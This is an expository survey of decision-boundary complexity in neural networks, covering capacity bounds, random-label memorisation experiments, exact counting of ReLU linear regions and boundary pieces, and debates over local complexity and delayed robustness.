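# Decision-boundary complexity in neural networks: measurement, generalisation and regularisation

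## Why measure the boundary and not the network's size

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph represented as a list of pixel values, and returns one label from a fixed list. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted label changes. In a neural network, the weights determine this function, and training adjusts them until the network's labels agree with the labels on a set of examples. Boundary complexity is any numerical measure of how intricate the resulting boundary is, such as how many flat pieces it has or how sharply it bends. Researchers have proposed such measures mainly hoping to explain, and perhaps improve, a network's accuracy on data outside the training set. Most of their experiments use small image classifiers or artificial two-dimensional data, and the results may not carry over to large models.

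### A picture in two dimensions

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses the example of someone who buys mangoes, rates the colour and softness of each from 0 to 1, then tastes it and labels it good or bad. Each mango is a point in a square. A classifier marks part of the square as "good", and the edge of that part is the decision boundary. Suppose the good mangoes form a loose cluster with a single bad one in the middle. One classifier draws a smooth curve around the cluster and misclassifies the bad mango. Another draws the same curve but cuts a tiny hole around the bad mango, so it classifies every training example correctly. If most of next season's mangoes that land in the hole are good, the hole makes the second classifier less accurate than the first on new mangoes.

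The generalisation gap is the error on unseen data minus the error on the training data, and in this example the hole widens it. This is usually called overfitting, a term with two senses. The survey *Deep learning* (2021) distinguishes fitting the data more closely than one should expect from predicting badly as a result, and deep networks often fit this closely without predicting badly. Here overfitting means the bad prediction. A regulariser is a term in the training objective, or a change in training, that favours simpler solutions. A common one is weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights.

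Many networks in this literature are ReLU networks, whose units output max(0, input). Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning it divides the input space into parts and computes one linear formula (plus a constant) on each. With two classes, the network returns a single number f(x) whose sign gives the label, so the boundary is the set where f(x) = 0. In the mango square, the boundary is a chain of straight segments. With more features, it is made of flat pieces of higher dimension.

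### Capacity belongs to a class of functions

The classical remedy for overfitting was to limit a model's capacity, which is the richness of the set of functions it can express. Statistical learning theory has two standard measures of capacity.

The VC dimension, after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension three. If three points form a triangle, some line produces each of the eight labellings, while no set of four points allows all sixteen. Rademacher complexity uses an average instead. Toss a coin for each of the n training inputs to give it a label σᵢ of +1 or −1, find the function h in the class that agrees best with the coins, and average the agreement over many rounds of tossing:

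Rademacher complexity = average over σ of [ max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

A value near 1 means that the class can fit practically any labelling of those inputs. Near 0, even its best function does little better on coin tosses than a guess. The number matters because it enters a generalisation bound, a proved upper limit on the error on unseen data. In the form that Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, give for two classes, every function in the class satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

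error on unseen data ≤ training error + Rademacher complexity + 3√(log(2/δ) / 2n).

The middle term is the same for every function in the class, so if one network architecture can produce both the smooth curve and the curve with the hole, the term has the same value for both. Applying the definitions to the single function that training found doesn't help either. One function cannot label even one point both ways, so its VC dimension is zero. It also agrees with coin tosses half the time on average, so its Rademacher complexity is zero too, however ragged its boundary. In *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers*, Piwek, Klukowski and Hu (2023) make the same criticism of the usual complexity measures in general, that they apply to groups of functions and cannot measure the complexity of one boundary.

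A class of functions can be complex even when each member is simple, and vice versa. Sterkenburg and colleagues recall that the class of sine curves whose only parameter is frequency has infinite VC dimension. Conversely, a class of ten boundaries, however ragged, can label at most three points in every possible way, because four points would need sixteen different functions. The classical guarantees for this class are therefore strong.

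### What networks do with random labels

In the 2010s it became hard to believe that limited capacity kept neural networks from overfitting. The decisive experiment appeared in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues. They took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, replaced every label with a random one, and trained standard networks on it without changing the training settings. Nothing in a photograph now predicted its label, so a network could fit the data only by memorising it. A small version of the Inception architecture, with about 1.6 million weights, reached 100% training accuracy but scored 9.78% on test images, which is chance. With the true labels and no explicit regulariser, the same network also reached 100% in training but scored 85.75% on test images. The generalisation gap was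 therefore about 14 points with true labels and 90 with random ones, although the network's capacity was the same.

The effect also appeared with larger images. On ImageNet, with about 1.3 million training photographs and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of random labels. Training took longer on random labels than on true ones, but only by a small constant factor. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, training accuracy stayed perfect and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

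Regularisers did not account for the difference either. Switching off weight decay and random cropping of the images lowered the small Inception network's test accuracy by about three points. On ImageNet, removing all the regularisers lowered accuracy by 18 points to 59.8%, still far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing. With weight decay and dropout (randomly silencing units during training) switched on, the ImageNet network still fitted 91% of the random labels. However, AlexNet, an older architecture, failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10 once weight decay was on.

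Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n distinct inputs of dimension d. They choose a direction along which no two inputs coincide, project the inputs onto it, and place the kink of one ReLU unit just before each projected point. Each unit is active only at its own point and later ones, so they can solve for the output weights one at a time without changing the outputs at earlier points. For CIFAR-10, with the images cropped as in the experiment, this takes roughly 102,000 weights, a small fraction of the number in the Inception network. The constructed network's output depends only on position along one line, so its boundary consists of parallel sheets, with at least one between any two neighbouring points of opposite label. The network fits the training set perfectly, but there is no reason to expect it to predict the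 labels of new inputs.

So we have to distinguish available capacity, which is everything the network could express, from used capacity, which is the complexity of the one function that training found. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, concludes only that bounds based on the architecture alone are usually too weak, not that networks cannot generalise. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) defines "effective capacity" more narrowly, as the set of functions that a given architecture and training procedure can reach on at least one data set. This does not save the classical account, because it still describes a set of functions, and the random-label experiment shows that the set is very large.

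Arpit and colleagues then used the boundary to estimate how much of its capacity a network uses. They searched a small box around each validation image for a point that the network labelled differently, and recorded how often they found one. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the share of images with such a point was much higher after training on random labels or random inputs than after training on real data. When only some of the labels were random, the share rose steeply as the network moved from fitting the real pattern to fitting the noise. This is fair evidence that memorising changes the boundary, but weaker evidence that it makes the boundary more intricate, since a flat boundary close to the data would also produce a high share.

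Real training also involves some memorising. Becker and colleagues trained an image network on the true ImageNet labels while training an extra output layer, and only that layer, to predict random labels from the network's internal features. The layer got about 70% of them right, so the features carried a good deal of information about individual images. Memorising less does not always improve prediction, since penalising this memorisation raised test accuracy by 1.5 points on ImageNet but lowered it on CIFAR-100, a 100-class data set for which they used a different architecture.

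*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that older tools, including PAC-Bayes bounds, already explain the random-label result. These bounds penalise the function that training selected according to the weight a prior gave it or the number of bits needed to store it, so the penalty can differ between real and random labels. Sterkenburg and colleagues are less satisfied, because such bounds are tight only when the prior favours functions that fit the data, which is an assumption about the learning problem. They also know of no theorem that ties the simplicity of an individual model to generalisation in the way VC theory does for classes of models. Measures of boundary complexity have the same difficulty. They at least describe the object that makes the predictions, but whether a simple boundary predicts well still has to be established.

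### The function and its zero set

Piwek and colleagues argue that the size of a network's weights or output, which many regularisers act on in some form, is the wrong thing to measure for classification. For any positive number λ, the functions f(x) and λf(x) have the same sign everywhere, so they have the same zero set and assign the same labels. As λ goes to zero, so do most of the usual norms of λf. Shrinking a norm can therefore leave every prediction unchanged. In a ReLU network, multiplying the last layer by λ is enough to do this.

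This argument shows only what is possible. In actual training, the loss depends on the size of f, so weight decay cannot scale the network down without changing the loss. Piwek and colleagues were surprised to find that weight decay strongly affected the geometry of their networks. Still, the weight norm and the number of boundary pieces did not always move together. On a two-dimensional spiral, adversarial training (training on slightly perturbed inputs that raise the loss) produced fewer boundary pieces but a larger weight norm than ordinary training did.

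In their other example, by contrast, a function is close to the right one everywhere and still has a bad boundary. Let η(x) be the probability that input x belongs to the positive class, so that the best possible classifier answers "positive" wherever η(x) is at least 1/2. Suppose noise flips each true label with probability 1/2 − ε. Then η(x) is 1/2 + ε where the true label is positive and 1/2 − ε where it is negative. An estimate that swaps these two values is off by only 2ε at every input, or 0.02 when ε = 0.01, yet it gets every true label wrong. If one instead estimates the positive region itself, and the estimate differs from the true region on a set of probability at most ε, then at most a fraction ε of the labels is wrong.

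How much this matters depends on the noise. Scored against fresh noisy labels, the swapped estimate errs 51% of the time and the best classifier 49%, a much smaller difference. Where the classes do not overlap, as Piwek and colleagues suppose for most image data, η is 0 or 1 on the data, and any estimate less than 1/2 away from it gives the right label. The scaling argument does not have this limitation, and it gives more support for measuring the boundary.

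### Three tests for a measure

The first test of a complexity measure is whether it stays the same when the weights change but no prediction does. *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of such changes. Doubling the first layer's weights and halving the second's leaves a ReLU network's function the same but usually changes the distance between the weights and their starting values, which is a popular complexity measure. Doubling the last layer's weights keeps every predicted label the same but doubles the output margin, the average lead of the correct label's score over the runner-up's. Any measure that depends only on the decision boundary passes this test.

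The measure must also be computable in high dimensions, since a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values. The boundary is harder to measure than network size because the network defines it only implicitly. The distance from a data point to the boundary passes the invariance test, but Li and colleagues note that computing it exactly is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient general method, and that even approximating it is hard. Counting the boundary's pieces exactly is also impractical for large networks.

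Finally, the measure should predict error on unseen data. At a minimum, it must differ between real and random labels, because *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) argues that a measure that comes out the same for both cannot explain generalisation. A stricter requirement is that the measure should stay steady when the test error does. *Position* (Zhang and Louis, 2025) checked this for the path norm, a measure built from the weights that is already unaffected by layer-by-layer rescaling, using a ResNet-50 on small pictures of clothing. With one common optimiser, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell as training data was added. With another optimiser at the same learning rate, it was about 0.1, and cutting that optimiser's learning rate tenfold raised it to between 100,000 and a million. The test error barely changed.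 Telling real labels from random ones is easier, since the gap between training and test error is 14 points for real labels and 90 for random ones, so a measure that can do this may still be useless for choosing between two networks that both work.

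## Counting the flat pieces of a ReLU boundary

The decision boundary of a two-class ReLU network consists of flat pieces, so counting them is an obvious way to measure its complexity. The count depends only on the boundary, so it passes the invariance test. It is less clear whether anyone can compute it for a network of useful size, or whether it predicts error on new data. Most of the theory concerns a related count, the number of linear regions. These are the parts of input space where the network computes a single affine function (a linear formula plus a constant).

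### How the regions arise

A unit in the first hidden layer outputs max(0, w·x + b), where x is the input, w is a list of weights and the bias b is a constant. It switches on or off at the hyperplane w·x + b = 0, which is a line if there are two inputs and a plane if there are three. Several units cut the space into cells. No unit switches inside a cell, so the layer's output there is an affine function of the input. With n inputs, m hyperplanes form at most

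C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,n)

cells, where C(m,j) is the number of ways to choose j things out of m. Hyperplanes in random positions reach this maximum. Three lines in the plane, for example, form 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 cells.

A unit in the second layer receives a different affine function in each cell, so the set of inputs at which it switches is straight inside a cell but bends where it crosses a first-layer hyperplane. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, draw an example with two inputs, three units in the first layer and one in the second. The three first-layer lines form seven cells. The bent line of the second-layer unit closes into a ring that splits six of them in two, which brings the total to 13.

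Each hidden unit in a ReLU network is either on or off, so a network with N hidden units has at most 2^N linear regions. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, showed that well-chosen weights make the number of regions grow exponentially with depth. With one input, p units can produce a zigzag that maps each of the intervals from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and so on up to p, onto the range from 0 to 1. The next layer receives only the zigzag's value, so any function it computes on that range is repeated p times across the original input. Each further layer multiplies the number of copies again.

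With n₀ inputs, the construction divides the units of each layer among the input coordinates and folds along each coordinate separately. The last hidden layer then cuts the folded space with ordinary hyperplanes. For L hidden layers of widths n₁, …, n_L, none of them smaller than n₀, the maximum number of linear regions is therefore at least

⌊n₁/n₀⌋^n₀ × … × ⌊n_{L−1}/n₀⌋^n₀ × [C(n_L,0) + … + C(n_L,n₀)],

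where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With two inputs and two hidden layers of 30 units, this gives 15² × 466 = 104,850 regions. The same 60 units in a single layer can make no more than 1,831. Nakahara, Kobayashi and Matsushima (2025), in *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions*, proved similar exponential growth for networks whose weights and biases are all −1, 0 or 1, so the effect does not require finely graded weights.

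### Typical counts are far smaller

The exponential bound describes the best choice of weights, so it concerns capacity, not the function that training finds. Montúfar and colleagues noted that the high counts are not limited to isolated settings of the weights. Every linear region has positive volume, so a small enough change to the weights preserves all of them. Random weights therefore have some chance of reaching the same count, though they added that this chance may be very small.

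*Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) shows that networks constructed to have very many regions are fragile. In a known construction, 3n + 4 units produce a sawtooth with 2^n teeth, but adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases destroyed most of this structure. The paper also proves that, for randomly initialised networks, the average number of regions along a line segment is roughly proportional to the number of units times the segment's length, with no multiplying factor for depth.

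Along a line, a new region begins whenever a unit's input crosses the threshold at which the unit switches. With ordinary random weights, that input does not oscillate over much of its range, so it crosses a typical threshold only a few times. Each unit therefore adds a roughly constant number of regions, whichever layer it is in. The number of regions would grow exponentially only if the functions inside the network were very steep or the thresholds lay exactly where small oscillations occur, and neither is likely at random.

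In a second paper, Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, extended the result to whole volumes of input space. For a network with N units and n inputs, where N is at least n, the average number of regions per unit volume in a large enough cube is at most

(T × N)^n / n!

The constant T depends on how steep the functions inside the network are and how the biases are distributed. A heuristic argument suggests that the average total over all of input space is about N^n / n!, roughly the same as for N units in a single layer.

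The theorem does not guarantee that T stays small during training, so Hanin and Rolnick checked this on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Along lines through the origin and a training image, they counted about one region per unit before training. The number stayed within a small factor of this for 20 epochs (passes through the training data), by which time the networks had a test accuracy of 95–98%. On planes through the origin and two training images, the count stayed near N²/2. The region count also remained comparable to its initial value when they trained on corrupted or random data. This is evidence against using it to measure used capacity, since such a measure should at least differ between real and random labels.

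Gaines and Bi recently trained small networks on three clusters of artificial data and listed every linear region. Their counts let us check the two formulas above in more than two dimensions. The table compares the formulas with the average counts for networks with five inputs and hidden layers of 16 units.

| Hidden layers | Regions after training | Same number of units in one layer | Maximum is at least |
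|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,885 | 6,885 | 6,885 |
| 2 | 269,000 | 242,825 | 1.67 million |
| 3 | 1.78 million | 1.93 million | 407 million |
| 4 | 5.03 million | 8.30 million | 99 billion |

The single-layer formula is never off by more than a factor of two, but with four layers the possible maximum is almost 20,000 times the measured number. However, "few" regions can still be an enormous number when there are many inputs. If a network has N units and at least as many inputs, Hanin and Rolnick's bound is 2^N per unit volume, no better than the trivial limit. A network with 192 hidden units on MNIST has fewer units than inputs, so the low counts apply to lines and planes through the space of images but not to the whole space.

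### A linear region is not a boundary piece

*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) identifies six definitions of "linear region" in common use. Under some of them, every combination of active units that occurs counts as a region, even if it occurs only on a set of inputs with no area. Under others, neighbouring parts of the input space are merged if the network computes the same formula on them. For one small network with two inputs and six hidden units, the count ranges from three to seven, depending on the definition. Hanin and Rolnick showed that neighbouring parts rarely share a formula when the weights are typical, so the choice of definition matters less in that case.

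Within a linear region, the network computes f(x) = a·x + c for some fixed a and c, and the equation a·x + c = 0 describes a hyperplane. If the hyperplane passes through the region, the part inside is one boundary piece. If it misses the region, every input there gets the same label. Crossing a boundary piece changes the label but not the formula, unlike crossing the border between two linear regions, which changes the formula but usually not the label. If we count each combination of active units as its own region, each region contains at most one piece, so there are never more pieces than regions, and there can be far fewer.

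Gaines and Bi proved a lemma that connects the two counts exactly, for all but exceptional weights. Adding a unit to the last layer increases the number of regions by the number of flat pieces in the set where that unit switches. Now suppose one applies a ReLU to the output f of a two-class network. The output becomes one more unit, and it switches exactly where f(x) = 0, so

boundary pieces = regions with a ReLU on the output − regions without it.

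In their drawing, if the fourth unit were the output, the boundary would be the ring, with 13 − 7 = 6 pieces.

### From a network to two sets of points

Piwek, Klukowski and Hu (2023) gave an algorithm that counts the boundary pieces exactly. They say earlier methods found only a larger set containing the boundary, and so gave only upper limits on the count. Their algorithm uses tropical geometry, a branch of mathematics in which taking a maximum replaces addition, and addition replaces multiplication.

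It starts by writing the network as a difference F − G, where F and G are each the maximum of finitely many affine functions. Such a maximum is always convex. The network's input is already affine, so at the start G is zero. Suppose the outputs of one layer have the form F − G, and the next layer multiplies them by a matrix of weights A. Split A into A⁺ − A⁻, where neither part has negative entries. Then

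A(F − G) = (A⁺F + A⁻G) − (A⁻F + A⁺G).

Both brackets are convex, because sums of convex functions with non-negative weights are convex. Call them F′ and G′. The ReLU preserves the form too, since

max(F′ − G′, 0) = max(F′, G′) − G′.

Repeating this for every layer puts the whole network in the form F − G.

The algorithm then turns each affine function a·x + c into the point (a, c), so a maximum of several functions becomes a finite set of points. The set's upper hull is like a sheet stretched tightly over the top of the points, where "up" is the direction of increasing c. A point below the hull represents a function that is never the largest, so the algorithm can delete the point without changing the maximum.

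Operations on functions now become operations on sets. The maximum of two functions corresponds to the union of their point sets. The sum of two functions corresponds to the Minkowski sum, written ⊕, which adds every point of one set to every point of the other. Multiplying a function by a positive number scales its points. If P and N are the sets for F and G, the update for one layer is

N(new) = A⁻P ⊕ A⁺N

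P(new) = (A⁺P ⊕ A⁻N) ∪ N(new).

Each unit has its own pair of sets. Multiplying by a matrix here means scaling the sets and taking their Minkowski sum. The output layer needs no union if it has no ReLU, which is usually the case.

Finally, the algorithm takes the upper hull of P and N combined. Each edge of this hull joins two points whose functions tie for the largest value at some inputs. If one point comes from P and the other from N, then F = G at those inputs, so f = 0 and the edge corresponds to a boundary piece. An edge with both ends in the same set marks only a kink in F or in G. The number of boundary pieces is therefore the number of mixed edges. A slightly more general rule covers the unusual case in which points of one set lie on the other's hull. The number of linear regions equals the number of corners on the upper hull of P ⊕ N.

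### An example with one input

Take the network

f(x) = max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 2) + 2 max(0, x − 4) − 1.

The network has three hidden units, which switch at x = 0, 2 and 4, so it has four linear regions. Its output is −1 up to x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 2, falls back to −1 at x = 4 and keeps rising after that. With one input, each boundary piece is a single point, and this network has three, at x = 1, 3 and 5, where the output crosses zero.

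To get the same answer from the algorithm, collect the positive terms in F and the negative ones in G:

F = max(0, x) + 2 max(0, x − 4)

G = 2 max(0, x − 2) + 1.

The function max(0, x) is the larger of 0x + 0 and 1x + 0, so its points are (0, 0) and (1, 0). The points of 2 max(0, x − 4), which is the larger of 0 and 2x − 8, are (0, 0) and (2, −8). The Minkowski sum of these two sets is

P = {(0, 0), (1, 0), (2, −8), (3, −8)}.

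G is the larger of 1 and 2x − 3, so

N = {(0, 1), (2, −3)}.

From left to right, the upper hull of the pooled points has corners at (0, 1), (1, 0), (2, −3) and (3, −8). The other two points, (0, 0) and (2, −8), lie directly below corners. The corners alternate between N and P, so all three edges are mixed and the boundary has three pieces. Two functions ax + c and a′x + c′ are equal at x = −(c′ − c)/(a′ − a), which is minus the slope of the line joining their points. The edges have slopes −1, −3 and −5, so the boundary pieces are at x = 1, 3 and 5.

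Changing the last term of f from −1 to −3 leaves P the same and makes N {(0, 3), (2, −1)}. The hull's corners are now (0, 3), (2, −1) and (3, −8). Both ends of the first edge belong to N, so it marks only the kink in G at x = 2. The other edge is mixed and has slope −7, which gives a single boundary point at x = 7. f still has four linear regions with borders in the same places, but moving it down by 2 has reduced the boundary pieces from three to one.

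### Counts on spirals and clusters

Piwek and colleagues applied the algorithm to networks trained on two artificial data sets, each with two inputs. In the first, the task was to separate two interleaved spirals with 300 training points on each, and the networks had two hidden layers of 30 units. The second consisted of nine round clusters on a three-by-three grid, and the hidden layers had ten units each. They trained some networks normally, some with random noise added to the inputs, and some with adversarial training. On the spirals, the noise and adversarial perturbations had a strength of 0.01, about the size of the margin (the distance from the data to the boundary). The table gives averages over ten runs, with standard deviations in brackets where the paper reports them.

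| Data and training | Boundary pieces | Linear regions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spirals, untrained | 90 (61) | 2,432 (179) | 50.2% |
| Spirals, ordinary | 377 (31) | 1,915 (207) | 93.6% |
| Spirals, noise | 272 (33) | 1,493 (114) | 99.15% |
| Spirals, adversarial | 259 (21) | 1,241 (135) | 99.35% |
| Clusters, untrained | 29 (17) | 290 (29) | 50.1% |
| Clusters, ordinary | 43 (5.3) | 190 (24) | 100% |
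| Clusters, noise | 41 (3.1) | 216 (26) | 100% |
| Clusters, adversarial | 36 (4.6) | 172 | 100% |

On the spirals, the trained networks with fewer boundary pieces were more accurate and more robust. Piwek and colleagues measured robustness by adding random noise to 2,000 test points. Ordinary training scored 94.3 out of 100, noise training 98.1 and adversarial training 98.9. The difference in pieces between ordinary training and the other two methods is much larger than the spread between runs, but the difference between noise and adversarial training is not.

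This is weak evidence that the number of pieces matters in itself. The comparison involves three training methods, which may affect accuracy in other ways, and ordinary training sometimes missed the shape of the spiral altogether. Nor does the boundary count separate the methods better than the region count does. From ordinary to adversarial training, the number of pieces fell by 31% and the number of regions by 35%. (Whether adversarial training simplifies boundaries in general is disputed.)

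A low count also doesn't guarantee accuracy. The untrained networks had by far the fewest pieces and did no better than guessing. A network with many more pieces than another can be almost as accurate. Piwek and colleagues show an ordinarily trained spiral network with 491 pieces and 99.65% accuracy, and an adversarially trained one with 254 pieces and 100% accuracy.

On the clusters, every trained network classified the test data perfectly, so there were no differences in accuracy for the count to predict. The count varied only from 43 to 36, and the difference between ordinary and noise training is within the spread between runs. The robustness score rose from 96.4 with ordinary training to 97.2 with adversarial training. Here the boundary and region counts did change in opposite directions, as noise training produced slightly fewer pieces but more regions than ordinary training.

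None of these experiments used random labels, so they don't tell us whether the number of boundary pieces passes even that minimum test.

In the table, only about one region in five contained a boundary piece after ordinary training on the spirals, and about one in 27 did before training. The initial number of pieces varied greatly from run to run, while the number of regions was fairly stable. The one-input example shows why this can happen, since adding a small constant to the network's output can add or remove many pieces without changing the regions. The region counts are close to the 1,831 that 60 units in one layer would produce, and far below the 104,850 that specially chosen weights could reach.

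During training, the number of boundary pieces typically rose, fell and then levelled off. The total number of regions and the sum of squared weights followed similar curves at different times. In most cases the sum of squared weights peaked first, then the number of regions, and last the number of boundary pieces, which also took longest to settle. Noise and adversarial training lengthened these delays. Without weight decay, both counts levelled off much earlier and hardly changed once the network had fitted the training data, while the weights kept growing. So at least on these data, much of the later simplification of the boundary seems to depend on weight decay.

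### The cost of an exact count

Piwek and colleagues say that the algorithm is impractical for large networks, and that the computation it needs grows especially with depth and the number of inputs. The Minkowski sums take most of the time. Suppose a unit in the second layer adds up the outputs of 30 first-layer units, each represented by two points. Choosing one point from each gives 2³⁰, or about a billion, combinations. With two inputs, deleting points below the upper hull after each addition leaves at most 466 of them. With 30 inputs or more, all billion can lie at corners of the hull, so deletion may remove none. Each unit in the next layer then has to add up sets that are already this large.

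Better programming can only partly solve this. Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting a network's linear regions exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions, even with one hidden layer, so no algorithm can do it in a reasonable time for every network unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether there is more than one region is NP-hard, and under similar assumptions no fast algorithm can approximate the number to within an exponential factor. These theorems are about regions, not boundary pieces, but any method that also yields the number of regions, as Piwek and colleagues' does, must be slow on some networks. Piwek and colleagues suspect that much of the computation could be avoided, because most of the Minkowski sums do not contribute directly to the boundary.

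Gaines and Bi offer another way to count, using an algorithm that starts in the region containing a chosen input. For each unit, it solves a small optimisation problem to check whether the set of inputs where the unit switches on or off forms a side of the region. If so, it records the region on the other side. It repeats this from each new region until it finds no more. The same check can find which regions contain a piece of the decision boundary if the network's output is treated as another unit. The algorithm avoids Minkowski sums but still has to visit every region.

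That is feasible for about five million regions, as in the networks with five inputs. For CIFAR-10, Gaines and Bi analysed only part of the network, two layers of 64 units that received a ten-dimensional summary of each image. Even then, they stopped the search after eight million regions. A search that moved only along the boundary would visit fewer regions, but it could miss parts of the boundary that are not connected to its starting point.

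Their main theorem is that a linear region of a network with d inputs has at most 2d neighbours on average, however wide or deep the network is, for all but exceptional weights. The regions that contained training data tended to have more neighbours than this. The theorem also applies to the pieces of a boundary, which have one dimension fewer, so a piece has at most 2(d − 1) neighbours on average. The average number of neighbours per piece would therefore be a poor measure of how intricate a boundary is, because it can be much the same for a boundary with a million pieces as for one with a thousand.

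### Small pieces count as much as large ones

Piwek and colleagues acknowledge that the count ignores the length and arrangement of the pieces. In the mango example, a network could cut a tiny triangular hole around the single bad mango by adding three boundary pieces. Another network might use 50 more pieces to follow the smooth outer curve more closely. By this count, the second network's boundary would be far more complex, although only the first network has memorised a training example.

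Montúfar and colleagues had already shown a case in which more pieces were better. For a two-class problem in the plane, they trained two networks with 20 hidden units each, one with a single hidden layer and the other with two layers of ten. The deeper network followed the desired boundary more accurately, using more linear pieces. When the true boundary is curved, a ReLU network needs many pieces to approximate it, so a low count can also mean that the network has not learned the shape.

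## How linear regions move during training

Two networks with the same number of linear regions can have them in very different places, and training moves them. Local complexity is the density of linear regions around data points. Researchers took an interest in it because, late in training, regions sometimes become sparser around the data and denser near the decision boundary, at about the time the network seems to improve on new or altered inputs. However, local complexity describes the whole function, so conclusions about the boundary need further argument.

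### Estimating the density without listing regions

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, estimate local complexity by checking which units switch on or off near a data point. They choose P random orthogonal directions and step a distance r from the point both ways along each. The 2P end points are the corners of a small neighbourhood. Most of their experiments use P = 25 and r = 0.005.

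The hyperplane at which a first-layer unit switches cuts the neighbourhood exactly when the unit's input is positive at some corners and negative at others. The method counts the units whose hyperplanes cut the neighbourhood, passes the corners through the layer, and treats the results as the corners of a new neighbourhood for the next layer. The local complexity at that point is the total count over all layers, which Humayun and colleagues usually average over about a thousand points.

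The count is exact only for the first layer, because each layer can bend the neighbourhood in ways the corners do not show. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the distortion stayed small for steps up to 0.014. Humayun and colleagues also compared the estimate with an exact count at 20 stages in the training of a small MNIST network, and the two followed a similar course. The estimate is the number of cuts, not regions, and ten hyperplanes can divide a neighbourhood into as few as 11 regions or as many as 1,024.

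### Three phases

Grokking is a rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. Researchers first reported it in 2022, in small transformers learning modular arithmetic. A typical task, used in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026), is to add two numbers modulo 97 after training on half of the possible sums.

Humayun and colleagues looked for a similar delay in robustness, meaning accuracy on inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause errors. Their attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly changes the image in the direction that raises the loss, within a fixed limit per pixel. They trained a four-layer network with 200 units per layer on 1,000 MNIST digits. Its robustness began to rise after about 10,000 training steps, by which time test accuracy had settled. A ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 also started to become robust after about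 10,000 steps, and by 200,000 it was almost as accurate on attacked images as on ordinary ones. They also found this "delayed robustness" in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in a ResNet18 on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and in a 12-layer language model trained on Shakespeare.

Local complexity went through three phases in these experiments. It fell at first, except when the initial weights were large. It then rose, generally until the network had fitted the training set. Finally, it fell around both training and test points, and this last fall always began before the delayed improvement. Humayun and colleagues call the last phase region migration, because plots of two-dimensional slices through the input space show the regions collecting around the decision boundary. In one MNIST network, after about 95,000 steps, two squares near the boundary contained about three times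 as many regions (88,362 and 123,156) as two squares of the same size further away (32,018 and 33,273).

This is probably because a function that is nearly flat around the data must change quickly between the classes, and additional regions let it do so. Humayun and colleagues could not explain why the migration happens so late.

The labels affect when regions migrate. Enlarging the MNIST training set from 1,000 images to 60,000 made migration come earlier with true labels but later with random ones. Hanin and Rolnick found a weaker effect when they counted regions along whole lines, as the counts stayed near their initial values even on corrupted data. However, a difference in timing does not provide a measure of a single trained network.

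Batch normalisation, a common component that rescales each unit's input to a standard mean and spread, places the borders between regions close to the training data. Networks with it became robust much later or not at all, and in a ResNet18 trained on the whole of ImageNet, local complexity kept rising. None of the networks in the main image experiments used it.

### Were the networks really robust?

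In *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*, van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (2026) reproduced both the late fall in local complexity and the delayed robustness to PGD. But they found the same MNIST networks much less robust to AutoAttack+, a stronger collection of attacks. They traced PGD's failure to two numerical problems that made the gradient of the loss, which PGD depends on, uninformative.

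One problem is the optimiser used in these experiments, Adam, which divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Once the network fits the data, the gradients become tiny, so the division can make the steps far too large and the loss unstable. AMSGrad, a variant of Adam, avoids this by dividing by the largest estimate so far. When van den Beemt and colleagues used it on the MNIST network with a squared-error loss, delayed robustness did not appear. Local complexity around the training points rose smoothly and levelled off, with no second fall.

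The other problem affects cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. As the network's output scores grow, small terms in the loss round to zero. On MNIST, using 64-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic kept local complexity stable and removed the delayed robustness. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, it only postponed the apparent robustness, but an attack that first scaled down the outputs reduced accuracy to almost zero at either precision.

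At least on MNIST, the late fall in local complexity seems to be largely a side effect of unstable training. Some robustness did remain on MNIST under the stronger attacks, and Humayun and colleagues had reported gains against AutoAttack in one experiment. Van den Beemt and colleagues suggest that the instabilities turn many units off permanently, leaving an effectively smaller network. These dead units would lower local complexity because they rarely switch on or off near the training data. But the fall began before most of them died, so they cannot explain how it started.

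This criticism concerns robustness rather than grokking in the original sense of delayed test accuracy. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) describes local complexity as falling after the training loss levels off and reaching a minimum when the network generalises. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* explains the delay without linear regions. In its account, the weights that give a low training loss only partly overlap with those that give a low validation loss. The training loss can keep falling after training accuracy reaches 100%, and this can move the weights into the overlap.

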